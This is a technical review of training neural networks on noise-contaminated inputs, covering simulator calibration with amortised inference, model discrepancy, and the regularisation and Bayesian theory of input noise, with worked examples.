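# Training neural networks on noise-contaminated data: what it protects against and what it misses

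## What it means to train on contaminated data

Contaminated training means adding random errors to a neural network's inputs during training while leaving the desired outputs unchanged. This is meant to help the network give good answers when the inputs it later receives contain errors. Researchers began studying the method around 1990, and it is now used to make image classifiers more robust, stabilise robots and fit scientific simulators to real measurements. Users have to choose the training errors in advance, usually without knowing what the real ones will look like.

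In *Generalized Machine Learning for Fast Calibration of Agent-Based Epidemic Models*, for example, Najafzadehkhoei, Vega Yon and colleagues (2025) trained a network entirely on simulated epidemics. Their simulator follows individual people as they pass from susceptible to infected to recovered (the "SIR" model). Given settings such as the chance of transmission per contact and the number of contacts per day, it produces a curve of new infections over 60 days. The network takes such a curve, along with the population size and the recovery rate, and estimates the transmission probability, the contact rate and R₀, the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible. On 5,000 new simulated epidemics with true R₀ between 1 and 5, its average error in R₀ was about 0.06. Training a network once on simulated pairs of settings and data, so that it can analyse any new data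 set immediately, is called amortised inference.

The group then gave the network Utah's daily confirmed COVID-19 cases from early March to early May 2020. No setting of the simulator reproduces that curve exactly. Simulated people mix evenly and never change their habits, whereas in Utah behaviour, public policy and reporting practices all shifted within weeks. Najafzadehkhoei and colleagues attribute the visible gap between the simulated and real curves in the early phase to these shifts. The network still returned its three parameter estimates within seconds. Nobody can check them directly, because the true transmission probability in Utah is unknown. The only check is to run the simulator with the estimates and compare the result with the reported counts, but in SIR models several different settings give almost the same curve. The resulting prediction band was narrower than that of a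 slower standard method, but this is little reassurance, because the network supplies a single set of parameters and the band leaves out the uncertainty about them.

The training curves in this case were clean simulator output. Contaminated training would differ only in that a program would add a synthetic error to each curve before passing it to the network. The network would still be trained to predict the parameters that generated the clean curve.

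### The training objective

Let $x$ be a clean input, $y$ the target that belongs to it, and $f$ the network. Let $\delta$ be a synthetic error drawn from a probability distribution $q$, the training error distribution. Contaminated training looks for the network that minimises

$$J_q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q}\big[\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\,\big].$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the network's answer lies from the target, for example by the squared difference. The inner average $\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q}$ runs over the synthetic errors and the outer one over the training pairs. Only the input contains the error, and $y$ stays the target of the clean $x$. Ordinary training is the case where $\delta$ is always zero. The formula also covers errors that scale with the data, such as a 5% undercount, if $q$ may depend on $x$.

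Training approximates the inner average by sampling. Each time a training example comes up, the program draws a new $\delta$, adds it to $x$, compares the network's output with $y$ and adjusts the weights a little. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) describes the same procedure. A flexible network could memorise the errors in one fixed noisy copy of the data, but drawing fresh noise on every pass gives each clean input many altered versions that all share one target.

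When the network is in use, the errors come from the actual error distribution, $p$. The user's average loss is $J_p(f)$, the same formula with $p$ in place of $q$. If $p$ and $q$ are equal, only the familiar problem of learning from enough examples remains. If they differ, training still lowers $J_q$, but a small $J_q$ does not in general guarantee a small $J_p$.

### Discrepancy, measurement noise and distribution shift

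Statisticians have a standard notation for imperfect simulators. It goes back to Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, who wanted to fit a simulator to data and at the same time correct for its inadequacy. In the form used by Bhatnagar, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Computer Model Calibration with Time Series Data using Deep Learning*, the model reads

$$Z = Y(\theta^*) + \delta .$$

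$Z$ is the real observation, $\theta^*$ the best parameter setting, $Y(\theta^*)$ the simulator's output at that setting, and $\delta$ the discrepancy between $Z$ and $Y(\theta^*)$. In the earlier notation, the simulator output $Y(\theta)$ is the clean input $x$, and the parameters $\theta$ are the target $y$. Kennedy and O'Hagan treated $\delta$ as a random function with mean zero and estimated it from the data together with the parameters. In contaminated training, the modeller doesn't estimate the particular $\delta$ in the data, but invents many and trains $f$ to return $\theta$ from $Y(\theta)+\delta$ for any of them.

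A small example in the slides *Uncertainty quantification* shows why the discrepancy cannot be ignored. The simulator is a straight line, $\theta x$, the truth is $\theta x/(1+x/20)$, and $\theta$ is 0.65 in both. At $x=1$ the simulator gives 0.65 and the truth is 0.62, but at $x=20$ the simulator gives 13 and the truth is 6.5. Fitting the line to observations around $x=20$ therefore gives a slope of about 0.33, half the correct value. Collecting more observations there makes the modeller surer of the wrong value, a point that the slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) extend to all models. In this example, "best setting" could mean either the slope that fits best or the true 0.65. In contaminated training it means the true value, because the target is always the parameter that generated the clean output.

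Measurement noise is the part of the difference that comes from recording, such as a miscounted test, a late report, or an imprecise gauge. Bhatnagar and colleagues include both this noise and the simulator's structural error in $\delta$. Averaging repeated measurements shrinks independent noise but does not correct for a process missing from the simulator. Real data are not always enough to tell the two apart. *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data* attributes a 7.0-day cycle in cases and deaths to testing and reporting, but some weekly cycles are real. *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases* gives an example of each kind. Certain cardiac illnesses are more common on Mondays, while mpox reports in England dipped on Fridays and Saturdays because laboratories processed fewer tests over the weekend.

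Distribution shift is the broadest of these terms and covers any difference between the training data and the data the network is used on. It can occur even with a perfect simulator. The Utah study simulated populations of 5,000 to 10,000 people, so unscaled counts from a state of more than three million would be far outside the network's training data.

A simulator is misspecified when no setting of its parameters produces data distributed like the real data. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, pointed out that earlier work had tested neural methods on data from the simulator itself, where misspecification cannot occur. They studied networks that return a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameters given the data, and found that modest, realistic misspecification made these posteriors erratic and misleading.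 Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *MA-SBI*, still call this problem the method's "persistent weakness".

### How an error can escape the training distribution

Adding errors during training helps only to the extent that $q$ represents the errors that matter. An unmodelled discrepancy is an error pattern whose form, size or correlation $q$ does not represent.

The noise added in training may differ in form from the error in real data. *OutbreakFlow* (Radev, Graw and colleagues, 2021) estimated that about four fifths of infectious people in Germany went undetected in the first months of the pandemic. Treating reported cases as infections therefore makes every count too low. Noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a count does not match this error at any strength.

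An error in real data may also have the form expected in training but be larger. Radev and colleagues built known reporting faults into their simulated epidemics: a delay, random noise and a weekly cycle shaped like a repeated half-wave. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* reports that a curve of the same kind fits the German weekly cycle well until day 297, counted from 1 March 2020. After that day, in late December, reporting patterns changed and the swings grew larger. A network trained only on cycles of the size seen in spring would have received winter data with larger swings than any in its training data.

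Correlation is the least obvious case. Ward and colleagues devised a test, still in use in 2026, in which 5% of each weekend day's infections go unreported until Monday. If the true number is a steady 1,000 a day, the records show 950 on Saturday, 950 on Sunday and 1,100 on Monday. The errors are therefore −50, −50 and +100, with none on the other days, and over a week they have mean zero and a standard deviation of about 46. Isotropic noise, which is independent and equally strong in every input, can match both figures without resembling the real errors. The chance that symmetric independent noise is negative on all 16 weekend days of an eight-week series and positive on all eight Mondays is 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. Such noise also changes the weekly totals, with a standard deviation of about 122 cases, whereas late reporting leaves every Tuesday-to-Monday total exactly right.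 Training on it therefore teaches the network to treat these totals as uncertain, although they are the most dependable numbers in the data. The SIR simulator cannot reproduce the day-to-day correlation that weekend reporting creates either, as *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) notes of a near-identical test.

### Noise in other places

*Harnessing the Power of Noise* (Abdolazimi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods of injecting noise into a neural network by whether the noise is added to the inputs, the outputs, the hidden layers, the weights or the gradients that drive learning. Only adding noise to the inputs counts as training on contaminated data, and results about the other methods do not necessarily apply to it.

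A network trained with squared loss on enough data tends towards the average target, or label, for each input, so zero-mean noise in the targets cancels out. Noise in the inputs does not cancel, because $f$ is usually curved and an altered input may resemble the clean version of another example.

Weight noise and input noise produce different patterns of error. An error in one input travels along all the connections that leave it, so the units of the next layer receive correlated errors, which independent weight noise does not produce. Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalization and Learning Trajectory*, added independent noise to every connection in a network, partly with inaccurate analog chips in mind. Their networks coped better with the removal of connections. Training with 40% weight noise also raised a classifier's accuracy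 at locating eyes in new photographs from about 68% to 75%.

### Three purposes

People have added noise to inputs for three purposes, and each places a different demand on $q$.

The oldest reason to train on noisy data is to smooth the learned function. Sietsma and Dow showed experimentally in 1991 that noisy inputs could improve a network's performance on new data. In 1992, Holmström and Koistinen justified the practice statistically by treating noisy examples as draws from a smoothed estimate of the data's distribution. Bishop proved in 1995 that weak input noise acts as a penalty on steep functions, and in 1996 An compared noise in inputs, outputs and weights. When noise is used this way to reduce overfitting, its distribution $q$ need not resemble any real error, and the user can tune its strength on clean held-out data.

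Researchers later used contaminated data to train networks to undo corruption. Vincent and colleagues popularized this in 2010 with denoising autoencoders, which receive a damaged input and are trained to reconstruct the clean original. The designer chooses the corruption, so $q$ is the right distribution during training.

The third purpose is to use synthetic errors in place of a simulator's unknown error. This purpose is the most demanding for $q$, which has to represent an error that nobody has observed separately. In 2020, Bhatnagar and colleagues applied the older idea of "learning with noise" to this task, with a network that estimates the parameters of a hydrological simulator. They presented the approach as a way to filter out the simulator's error without a strong assumption about it or the specific knowledge of its form that rival methods need. Arunkumar and colleagues count the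 need for an explicit description of the noise as a weakness of methods that add noise to simulator output. Their objection applies here too, because somebody has to write the program that draws the errors, although training on many varied errors is less restrictive than fixing one.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every error that meets its assumptions, which often means weak noise or a $q$ equal to $p$. In simulation studies, researchers know the true parameters, so they can measure the error of each estimate and the interval coverage, the share of cases in which an uncertainty interval contains the true value. But they also choose the "real" error, and may choose one that resembles $q$. Simulation-based calibration tests whether posteriors are right on average over data sets drawn from the model, and Radev and colleagues warn that it cannot detect a gap between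 simulator and reality. In controlled corruption experiments, researchers apply to real images a kind of damage that the training left out. This isolates the effect of a difference between $p$ and $q$, but only for damage that a programmer can specify. Tests on naturally occurring errors use the real $p$, but often there is no true answer to compare with, as in Utah. In a feedback loop, the network's output helps determine its next input, so $p$ depends on $f$ itself, and only running the whole system shows whether small errors die out or build up.

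## Theory of weak noise: a penalty on steep functions

A short calculation shows that, to a first approximation, training with small added noise makes the function a network learns less steep around the training examples. This is the best-known theoretical result about the method, but it depends on several conditions.

### Expanding the loss

Take a network with one output $f(x)$ and squared loss, and let $\delta$ be isotropic noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each input. For small $\delta$, a Taylor expansion estimates the output at the corrupted input from the slopes and curvature at the clean one:

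$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla f+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists the slope of $f$ in each input, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Subtracting the target $y$, squaring, and keeping terms up to second order in $\delta$ gives

$$(f(x+\delta)-y)^2\approx(f-y)^2+2(f-y)\,\delta\cdot\nabla f+(\delta\cdot\nabla f)^2+(f-y)\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

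The next step is to average over the noise. The second term vanishes because $\delta$ has mean zero. Since the errors in different inputs are uncorrelated, $(\delta\cdot\nabla f)^2$ averages to $\sigma^2|\nabla f|^2$ and $\delta^\top H\delta$ averages to $\sigma^2\Delta f$, where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives in each input. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(f(x+\delta)-y)^2\big]\approx(f-y)^2+\sigma^2|\nabla f|^2+\sigma^2(f-y)\,\Delta f .$$

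The first term is the clean loss. The middle term is never negative and grows with the steepness of the function. The last term can have either sign. For example, if $f(x)=x^2$ and the target at $x=0$ is 1, the slope there is zero, the second derivative is 2, and the formula gives $1-2\sigma^2$. Noise lowers the loss here because it pushes the output up from 0 towards the target. For Gaussian noise, the exact value is $1-2\sigma^2+3\sigma^4$.

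This example also shows that the last term should have a factor of 1, as in Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*. Bishop prints the term with an extra factor of ½, and so do Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*. The error is harmless because these papers later drop the term.

Matsuoka had made a more serious error in 1992, claiming that training with input noise is equivalent to reducing the network's sensitivity. Bishop notes that Matsuoka mishandled the second-order terms. Grandvalet and Canu corrected the calculation and its conclusion in *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"* (1995).

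### When the last term can be dropped

Bishop argued that the last term does not matter once training has finished. Let $m(x)$ be the average target for input $x$, which minimises the clean squared loss. Averaged over the targets, the last term is $\sigma^2(f-m)\Delta f$. Weak noise moves the best function away from $m$ by order $\sigma^2$, so at the minimum the whole term is of order $\sigma^4$ and negligible. That leaves the clean loss plus $\sigma^2|\nabla f|^2$, a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises the size of a function's derivatives. The argument still holds if individual targets lie far from $f$, as long as the differences average out at each input.

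The argument requires weak, zero-mean, uncorrelated noise and a large data set. The network must also be flexible enough to represent $m$, and training must reach the global minimum. Rifai and colleagues objected that nothing guarantees the cancellation during training. If predictions are too high or too low on average, strong curvature can lower the loss through the last term, which may lead training to a poor solution. Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, drop the term if either the network is nearly linear along the noise or its predictions are nearly correct. They therefore expect the approximation to improve as training converges.

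The argument has a gap even at the minimum, because a term that is zero at a point can still have a slope there, which moves the minimum. Suppose the true function is $x^2$ and the inputs are spread evenly over a wide range. A network trained with noise receives only $z=x+\delta$, so its best prediction is the average of $x^2$ over the clean inputs that could have produced $z$, which is $z^2+\sigma^2$. Minimising the clean loss plus $\sigma^2 (f')^2$ instead requires $f-\sigma^2f''=x^2$. Away from the ends of the range, the solution is $x^2+2\sigma^2$, so the penalty alone gives twice the true shift.

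This fits An's (1996) conclusion in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* that input noise introduces penalties "related to, but distinct from" those of standard regularisation. In An's simulations, input noise improved performance on new data in both a regression and a classification problem, while weight noise helped only in classification.

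The argument does hold for a network with enough weights to fit the clean targets exactly in many ways. For every such fit, $f-y$ is zero at each training point, so the last term vanishes. Training with very weak noise then selects the fit with the smallest average squared slope at the training points. Many modern networks are large enough for this to apply.

Rifai and colleagues tested input noise and an explicit slope penalty on handwritten digits. On the MNIST data set, an ordinary network misclassified 1.82% of test images, one trained with noisy inputs 1.33%, and one trained with the slope penalty 1.31%. On the USPS data set, each method lowered the error from 5.74% to 4.85%. The theory predicts such close results, but two networks with equal error rates may have learned different functions.

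### Linear models and ridge regression

In a linear model $f(x)=wx$ the second derivative is zero, so the last term disappears and the expansion is exact for noise of any strength. Let the input have mean zero and variance 1, let the true slope be 2, and let $\sigma^2=0.25$. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w(x+\delta)-2x)^2\big]=(w-2)^2+0.25\,w^2 ,$$

and it is lowest at $w=2/1.25=1.6$. Ridge regression, which adds a multiple of $w^2$ to the clean loss, gives exactly the same slope when that multiple is 0.25.

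On clean inputs, the slope of 1.6 has a loss of 0.16 and the true slope has none. If the inputs the model receives after training contain independent errors of variance $v$, the losses are $0.16+2.56v$ and $4v$, so the fit to contaminated data is better once $v$ exceeds about 0.11. At $v=0.25$, for example, the losses are 0.80 and 1.00. Training noise can therefore help even when its variance is more than twice that of the actual errors.

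With several uncorrelated inputs, shrinkage depends on how much each one varies. An input with variance $s$ keeps a fraction $s/(s+\sigma^2)$ of its true coefficient. At $\sigma^2=0.25$, that is 94% for an input with variance 4 but only 17% for one with variance 0.05. If the weakly varying input carries important information, the model loses most of it. *Diffusion Removes Langevin's Conditioning Dependence* (2026) describes the same lack of selectivity in a linear Gaussian model, where ordinary gradient descent regularises only the directions that the data leave undetermined, while added noise regularises all of them. *Regularizing the effect of input noise injection in feedforward neural networks training* notes that users of neural networks often don't know beforehand whether the smoothness that noise imposes suits the unknown function.

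These formulas assume infinitely many noisy copies. With a finite number, the result is only approximately ridge regression, as Hastie (2020) points out in *Ridge Regularization*. For other zero-mean changes to the inputs of a linear model, *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) derives a ridge penalty weighted by the covariance of those changes.

### Networks with a fixed first layer

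A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so that training adjusts only the output weights $w$. It is nonlinear in the input but linear in everything that training can change, which makes an exact analysis possible. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of hidden-unit outputs, or features. Under noise, these features have a mean $\bar\varphi(x)$ and a covariance $\Lambda(x)$, and the expected loss is

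$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(w\cdot\varphi(x+\delta)-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot\bar\varphi(x)-y)^2+w^\top\Lambda(x)\,w .$$

This is the usual split of a squared error into bias and variance, and it holds for noise of any strength. Noise makes the model fit the targets with averaged features, and it adds a ridge penalty that is largest for the combinations of features that the noise disturbs most. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, use this split to predict test error for a wide range of random changes to the data. They find that such changes can substantially reduce the fitted model's variance without necessarily increasing its bias steadily.

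Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, had worked out the penalty for Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise. They gave the model $\ell$ noisy copies of each example. As $\ell$ goes to infinity, training becomes equivalent to fitting clean data with a modified activation function (the function that each hidden unit applies to its input) and the added penalty

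$$\tfrac12\,w^\top R\,w,\qquad R=\hat\mu_1^2\,F^\top F+\mu_3^2\,I .$$

$F$ contains the first-layer weights. The constant $\hat\mu_1$ measures the linear part of a hidden unit's response to the noise, and $\mu_3$ measures the rest. Both depend on the activation function and the noise strength. In simulations with noise as strong as the inputs, 180 copies per example gave nearly the same error as the limit.

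The number of copies also affects overfitting. Without noise, the test error peaks when there are about as many features as training examples, because that is just enough features to fit every target. With $\ell$ noisy copies of each example, the model has $\ell$ times as many points to fit, so the peak moves to $\ell$ times as many features.

Dhifallah and Lu's result depends on a conjecture that the nonlinear features can be replaced by Gaussian ones with matching means and covariances. Their simulations support the conjecture, but they did not prove it in general. Unlike their model, a fully trained network can change its first layer, so it can reduce the penalty by learning features that the noise barely affects.

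### How the kind of noise changes the penalty

If the errors in different inputs are correlated, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the penalty $\sigma^2|\nabla f|^2$ becomes $\nabla f^\top\Sigma\,\nabla f$. This mainly penalizes changes of $f$ in the directions where the noise is strong.

Suppose the training errors imitate late weekend reporting, so that each is a random positive or negative multiple of the weekend pattern. A network that outputs the Tuesday-to-Monday total then incurs no penalty, because late reporting doesn't change that total. Isotropic noise with the same standard deviation adds 15,000 to this network's squared loss.

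Ballyk and colleagues applied the idea to 12,000 magnetic brain recordings of one person imagining digits. They separated out the disturbances caused by eye movements and heartbeats, then added them back at random strengths during training. One network trained this way reached 77.6% accuracy, 4.7 percentage points higher than when trained on the real recordings alone. That comparison does not measure how much of the gain came from the shape of the noise.

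Impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, does not have mean zero. It replaces each pixel, with probability $\rho$, by either black (0) or white (1), chosen at random. The average change to a pixel of brightness $x$ is therefore $\rho(\tfrac12-x)$. At $\rho=0.1$, a white pixel falls to 0.95 on average and a mid-grey one stays the same. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, expanded the loss $L$ for this case:

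$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[L(x+\delta)]\approx L(x)+\rho\,\big(\tfrac12-x\big)\cdot\nabla L+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\big(\tfrac12-x_i+x_i^2\big)\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

They call the first-order term a Jacobian regularisation, a penalty on the sensitivity of the loss to the input, and support this by showing that the size of the gradient limits how large the term can be. But the term can be negative, so reducing it does not necessarily make the gradient smaller. The first two terms together can be read more directly as an approximation of the loss on an image with lower contrast. On this reading, impulse noise trains the network to classify a slightly greyer picture, and the last term accounts for the random scatter around it.

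Wiemann and colleagues also leave out the products of errors in different pixels, which average $\rho^2(\tfrac12-x_i)(\tfrac12-x_j)$. This is reasonable for small $\rho$. The experiments alternate clean and noisy phases of training and report better accuracy on clean and corrupted images, but they use values of $\rho$ up to 0.65. At that level $\rho^2$ is 0.42, and there are far more pairs of pixels than single pixels, so the omitted products may not be negligible. Larger batches do not remove them, because their averages are generally not zero.

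For Gaussian noise, the same paper finds no first-order term and describes the effect as a curvature penalty, $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta L$. This appears to conflict with Bishop's penalty on slopes, but the curvature in question is that of the loss, not of the network. For squared loss, differentiating $(f-y)^2$ twice gives

$$\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta L=\sigma^2|\nabla f|^2+\sigma^2(f-y)\,\Delta f ,$$

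the same two terms as before. Gaussian noise therefore penalises steep functions too.

Classifiers are usually trained with a different loss, cross-entropy, which makes the penalty also depend on the network's confidence. For a classifier with two classes, Bishop's formula becomes $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)|\nabla a|^2$, where $a$ is the score before it is converted into the probability $p$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so weak noise has little effect around examples that the network already classifies with confidence.

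### Noise that follows the shape of the data

High-dimensional data often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, known as a manifold. Isotropic noise mostly pushes examples off this surface. If the surface has 10 dimensions and the space has 1,000, only 1% of the noise variance lies along it. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore removed the part of the noise perpendicular to the surface and showed that the remaining noise penalises only slopes along the surface.

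When data lie on a curved surface, even a step in a tangent direction leaves the surface. For example, a tangent step of length 0.5 from a sphere of radius 1 ends 1.12 from the centre. Jacobsen and colleagues also tested noise that follows the shortest path along the surface and noise that moves along it in small random steps. On strongly curved surfaces in three dimensions, training with noise adapted to the surface led to better predictions than training with ordinary Gaussian noise. On simpler surfaces, it did at least as well as training without noise.

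Fitting a simulator calls for the opposite choice. A deterministic simulator with three parameters and a 60-day output produces curves on a three-dimensional surface in a 60-dimensional space. Moving along that surface means changing the parameters, so the network's estimates must change too. They can stay the same for moves off the surface without any loss of accuracy on clean output. Among networks that fit the clean output exactly, weak isotropic noise favours those whose estimates don't change with perpendicular moves. An ordinary least-squares fit behaves the same way for small errors. Any part of a discrepancy that lies along the surface still shifts the estimate, because it looks like a change in the parameters.

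### Larger errors

The slope penalty controls the function only very close to the training points, as Rifai and colleagues stress. If a function is flat at a training point but jumps at a distance of 0.3 from it, the slope at that point is zero and there is no penalty. Real noise can reach the jump, but Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 crosses it only about once in 740 draws, so training does little to remove it, even though an actual error of 0.5 in that direction would always cross it.

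Increasing the training noise penalizes such jumps more heavily, but it also makes the expansion unreliable. In the earlier example with $f(x)=x^2$ and a target of 1, noise of variance 1 gives an approximate loss of −1, although a squared error can't be negative and the exact value is 2. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron treat averaging the loss over Gaussian noise as heat diffusion in *Noise Injection* (1997). In this picture, the accuracy of the approximation depends on how smooth the network is overall, not just at the training points.

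Dropout, which randomly switches off units in a network during training, raises a similar difficulty because switching off a unit is not a small change. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) concludes that recent accounts of dropout as an added penalty are ill-founded and that the approximation behind them does not apply in general.

Strong noise needs a theory that does not assume small errors. Koistinen and Holmström (1991), in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise*, connected noisy training with kernel regression, which predicts the answer at a point as a weighted average of the training targets. For squared loss, a fully flexible network trained on unlimited noisy copies learns exactly such an average, weighting each target by the probability density of the error that would turn its clean input into the observed input.

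## Theory of strong noise: inference under an assumed error

The weighted average that Koistinen and Holmström derived is the best estimate of the target for someone who has the clean training data and believes that errors come from $q$. This holds for errors of any size.

### What squared loss teaches

Write $z=x+\delta$ for the corrupted input, and suppose the network is flexible enough to give a separate answer for every $z$. Among all the training examples that produce a particular $z$, the average squared loss splits into two parts:

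$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(f(z)-y)^2\,\big|\,z\big]=\big(f(z)-\mathbb{E}_q[y\,|\,z]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_q(y\,|\,z).$$

The second part is the spread of the targets that remains once $z$ is known, and the network cannot change it. The first part is zero when the network outputs the mean of the targets. With enough data and capacity, training therefore leads to that mean, which Bayes' rule expresses as

$$f_q(z)=\mathbb{E}_q[y\,|\,z]=\frac{\iint y\,\pi(x,y)\,q(z-x)\,dx\,dy}{\iint \pi(x,y)\,q(z-x)\,dx\,dy}.$$

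Here $\pi(x,y)$ is the density of the clean training pairs, and $q(z-x)$ is the weight of each pair.

Suppose a simulator has only two settings, $\theta=1$ with output 10 and $\theta=2$ with output 14, both equally common in training, and the network receives the value 11. If the training errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the first setting has a probability of 98% and the network returns an estimate of 1.02. With a standard deviation of 2, the probability falls to 73% and the estimate rises to 1.27. If the training errors instead only lower the output, by anything from 0 to 5, as undercounting would, an output of 10 cannot have become 11, so the network returns 2.

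The three cases use the same simulator and observation and differ only in the noise. Choosing the training noise therefore makes a statistical assumption about the real error, even if the programmer thinks of it as data augmentation. The choice of training examples matters in the same way, because $\pi$ acts as the prior, the distribution of the parameters before any data are observed.

### Likelihood losses and the posterior

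A network for amortised inference usually returns a whole distribution $g(\theta\,|\,z)$ instead of a single estimate. It trains on the loss $-\log g(\theta\,|\,z)$, which is small when the network gives the true parameter a high probability density. The average of this loss at a given $z$ also has two parts. One is the entropy of the posterior under $q$, which does not depend on the network. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that posterior to $g$, a measure of mismatch that is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The best possible network therefore returns

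$$\pi_q(\theta\,|\,z)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\int \pi(x\,|\,\theta)\,q(z-x)\,dx .$$

The integral averages over the outputs $x$ that a random simulator can produce at setting $\theta$. Similarly, the cross-entropy loss leads a classifier to output the probability of each class given the corrupted input.

Approximate Bayesian computation, an older method of fitting simulators, leads to the same posterior. It draws a parameter from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps the parameter if the output lies within a chosen tolerance of the real data. Wilkinson (2008), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, proved that the accepted parameters are exact draws from a posterior if the discrepancy between the simulator's output and the data is independent of the output and uniform over the tolerance region. Wilkinson described this as "exact inference, but for the wrong model".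 Users had previously regarded the tolerance as a source of approximation error.

Wilkinson then replaced the sharp cut-off with an acceptance probability proportional to the assumed error density, evaluated at the difference between the data and the simulator output. If $q$ is that density, the method targets the distribution given by the formula above. Unlike an amortised network, it needs new simulations for each data set.

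The shape of the assumed error matters more as the error gets larger. In one of Wilkinson's examples, the output scatters around a single unknown mean and the observation is 0. With a uniform error between −1 and 1, the formulas give a posterior whose peak is 18% lower than with a normal error of the same variance. With one between −0.1 and 0.1, the difference is about 1%. Wilkinson considers uniform errors a poor choice in most applications because they rule out any error larger than the tolerance.

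Wilkinson also distinguishes between using the error term for measurement error and using it for error in the simulator itself. Scientists usually have some idea of the size and distribution of their measurement errors, but simulator error is harder to describe. If only the strength of the error is unknown, the modeller can treat it as one more parameter and infer it. In contaminated training, this means drawing a new noise strength for each training example. The network can then estimate how noisy an input is from its scatter.

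### A scalar example

Let $\theta$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the input be $x=\theta+\varepsilon$, where the measurement noise $\varepsilon$ also has variance 1. Half of the variance in $x$ comes from $\theta$, so the best estimate of $\theta$ is $x/2$. Contaminated training adds further noise of variance 1. Only a third of the input's variance then comes from $\theta$, so the network learns to divide its input by 3.

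An estimate $wx$ has a mean squared error of $(1-w)^2+w^2v$, where $v$ is the total variance of the errors in the input. This gives four cases:

| Estimate | Data without the extra noise ($v=1$) | Data with the extra noise ($v=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x/2$, ordinary training | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| $x/3$, contaminated training | 0.556 | 0.667 |

Training on contaminated data raises the error by 11% if the extra noise never appears and lowers it by 11% if it does. The two estimates are equally good when the real data contain extra noise of variance 0.4. Overfitting plays no part, because the example assumes unlimited data. The network trained without extra noise already gives the exact answer for data without it, so any further shrinkage increases the error on such data.

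With a likelihood loss, training on contaminated data also raises the network's predicted posterior variance from 1/2 to 2/3. The 95% intervals from ordinary training contain the true value only 89% of the time on data with the extra noise. Contaminated training gives intervals that are slightly too wide for data without that noise, where they contain the true value about 97% of the time.

### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

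Assuming normal noise shrinks every input by the same proportion, however implausible the input is. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (Hayashi, 2020) describes the problem this causes when a normal prior and a normal observation lie far apart. In the scalar example, an input of 10 gives an estimate of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The estimate is seven of these standard deviations from both the observation and the prior mean, so it fits neither.

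Heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are rare but not negligible, leads to a different function. Suppose 90% of the input errors have variance 1 and 10% have variance 100, for an overall variance of 10.9. The table compares the best estimate of $\theta$ under this mixture with the best estimates under normal errors.

| Input | Normal errors, variance 1 | Normal errors, variance 10.9 | Mixture, variance 10.9 |
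|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The last two columns assume the same error variance but give very different estimates. Strong normal noise makes the network nearly ignore ordinary inputs. With the mixture, the network treats ordinary inputs almost as if the large errors didn't exist. At an input of 6, the probability that a large error is responsible is 99%, and the estimate drops back towards the prior mean. With Student-t errors, the usual heavy-tailed choice in statistics, the estimate goes all the way to zero as the input grows. According to Hayashi, Dawid first showed formally in 1973 how heavy tails cause an estimate to ignore an outlier.

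*Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) shows the same contrast for a fitted line. The experiment drew 20 points around a line with slope 1, then moved the last point steadily upwards. The estimated slope followed the outlier without limit under normal errors, but not under Student-t errors. Gagnon's proof covers a wide range of heavy-tailed error distributions, but it also requires a prior whose tails fall off quickly. This condition matters because an extreme input can mean either a large error or an unusual parameter, and whichever has the heavier-tailed distribution is the more credible explanation. A simulator user who trains on heavy-tailed errors and a narrow range of parameters will get a network that attributes extreme inputs to error even when unusual parameters produced them.

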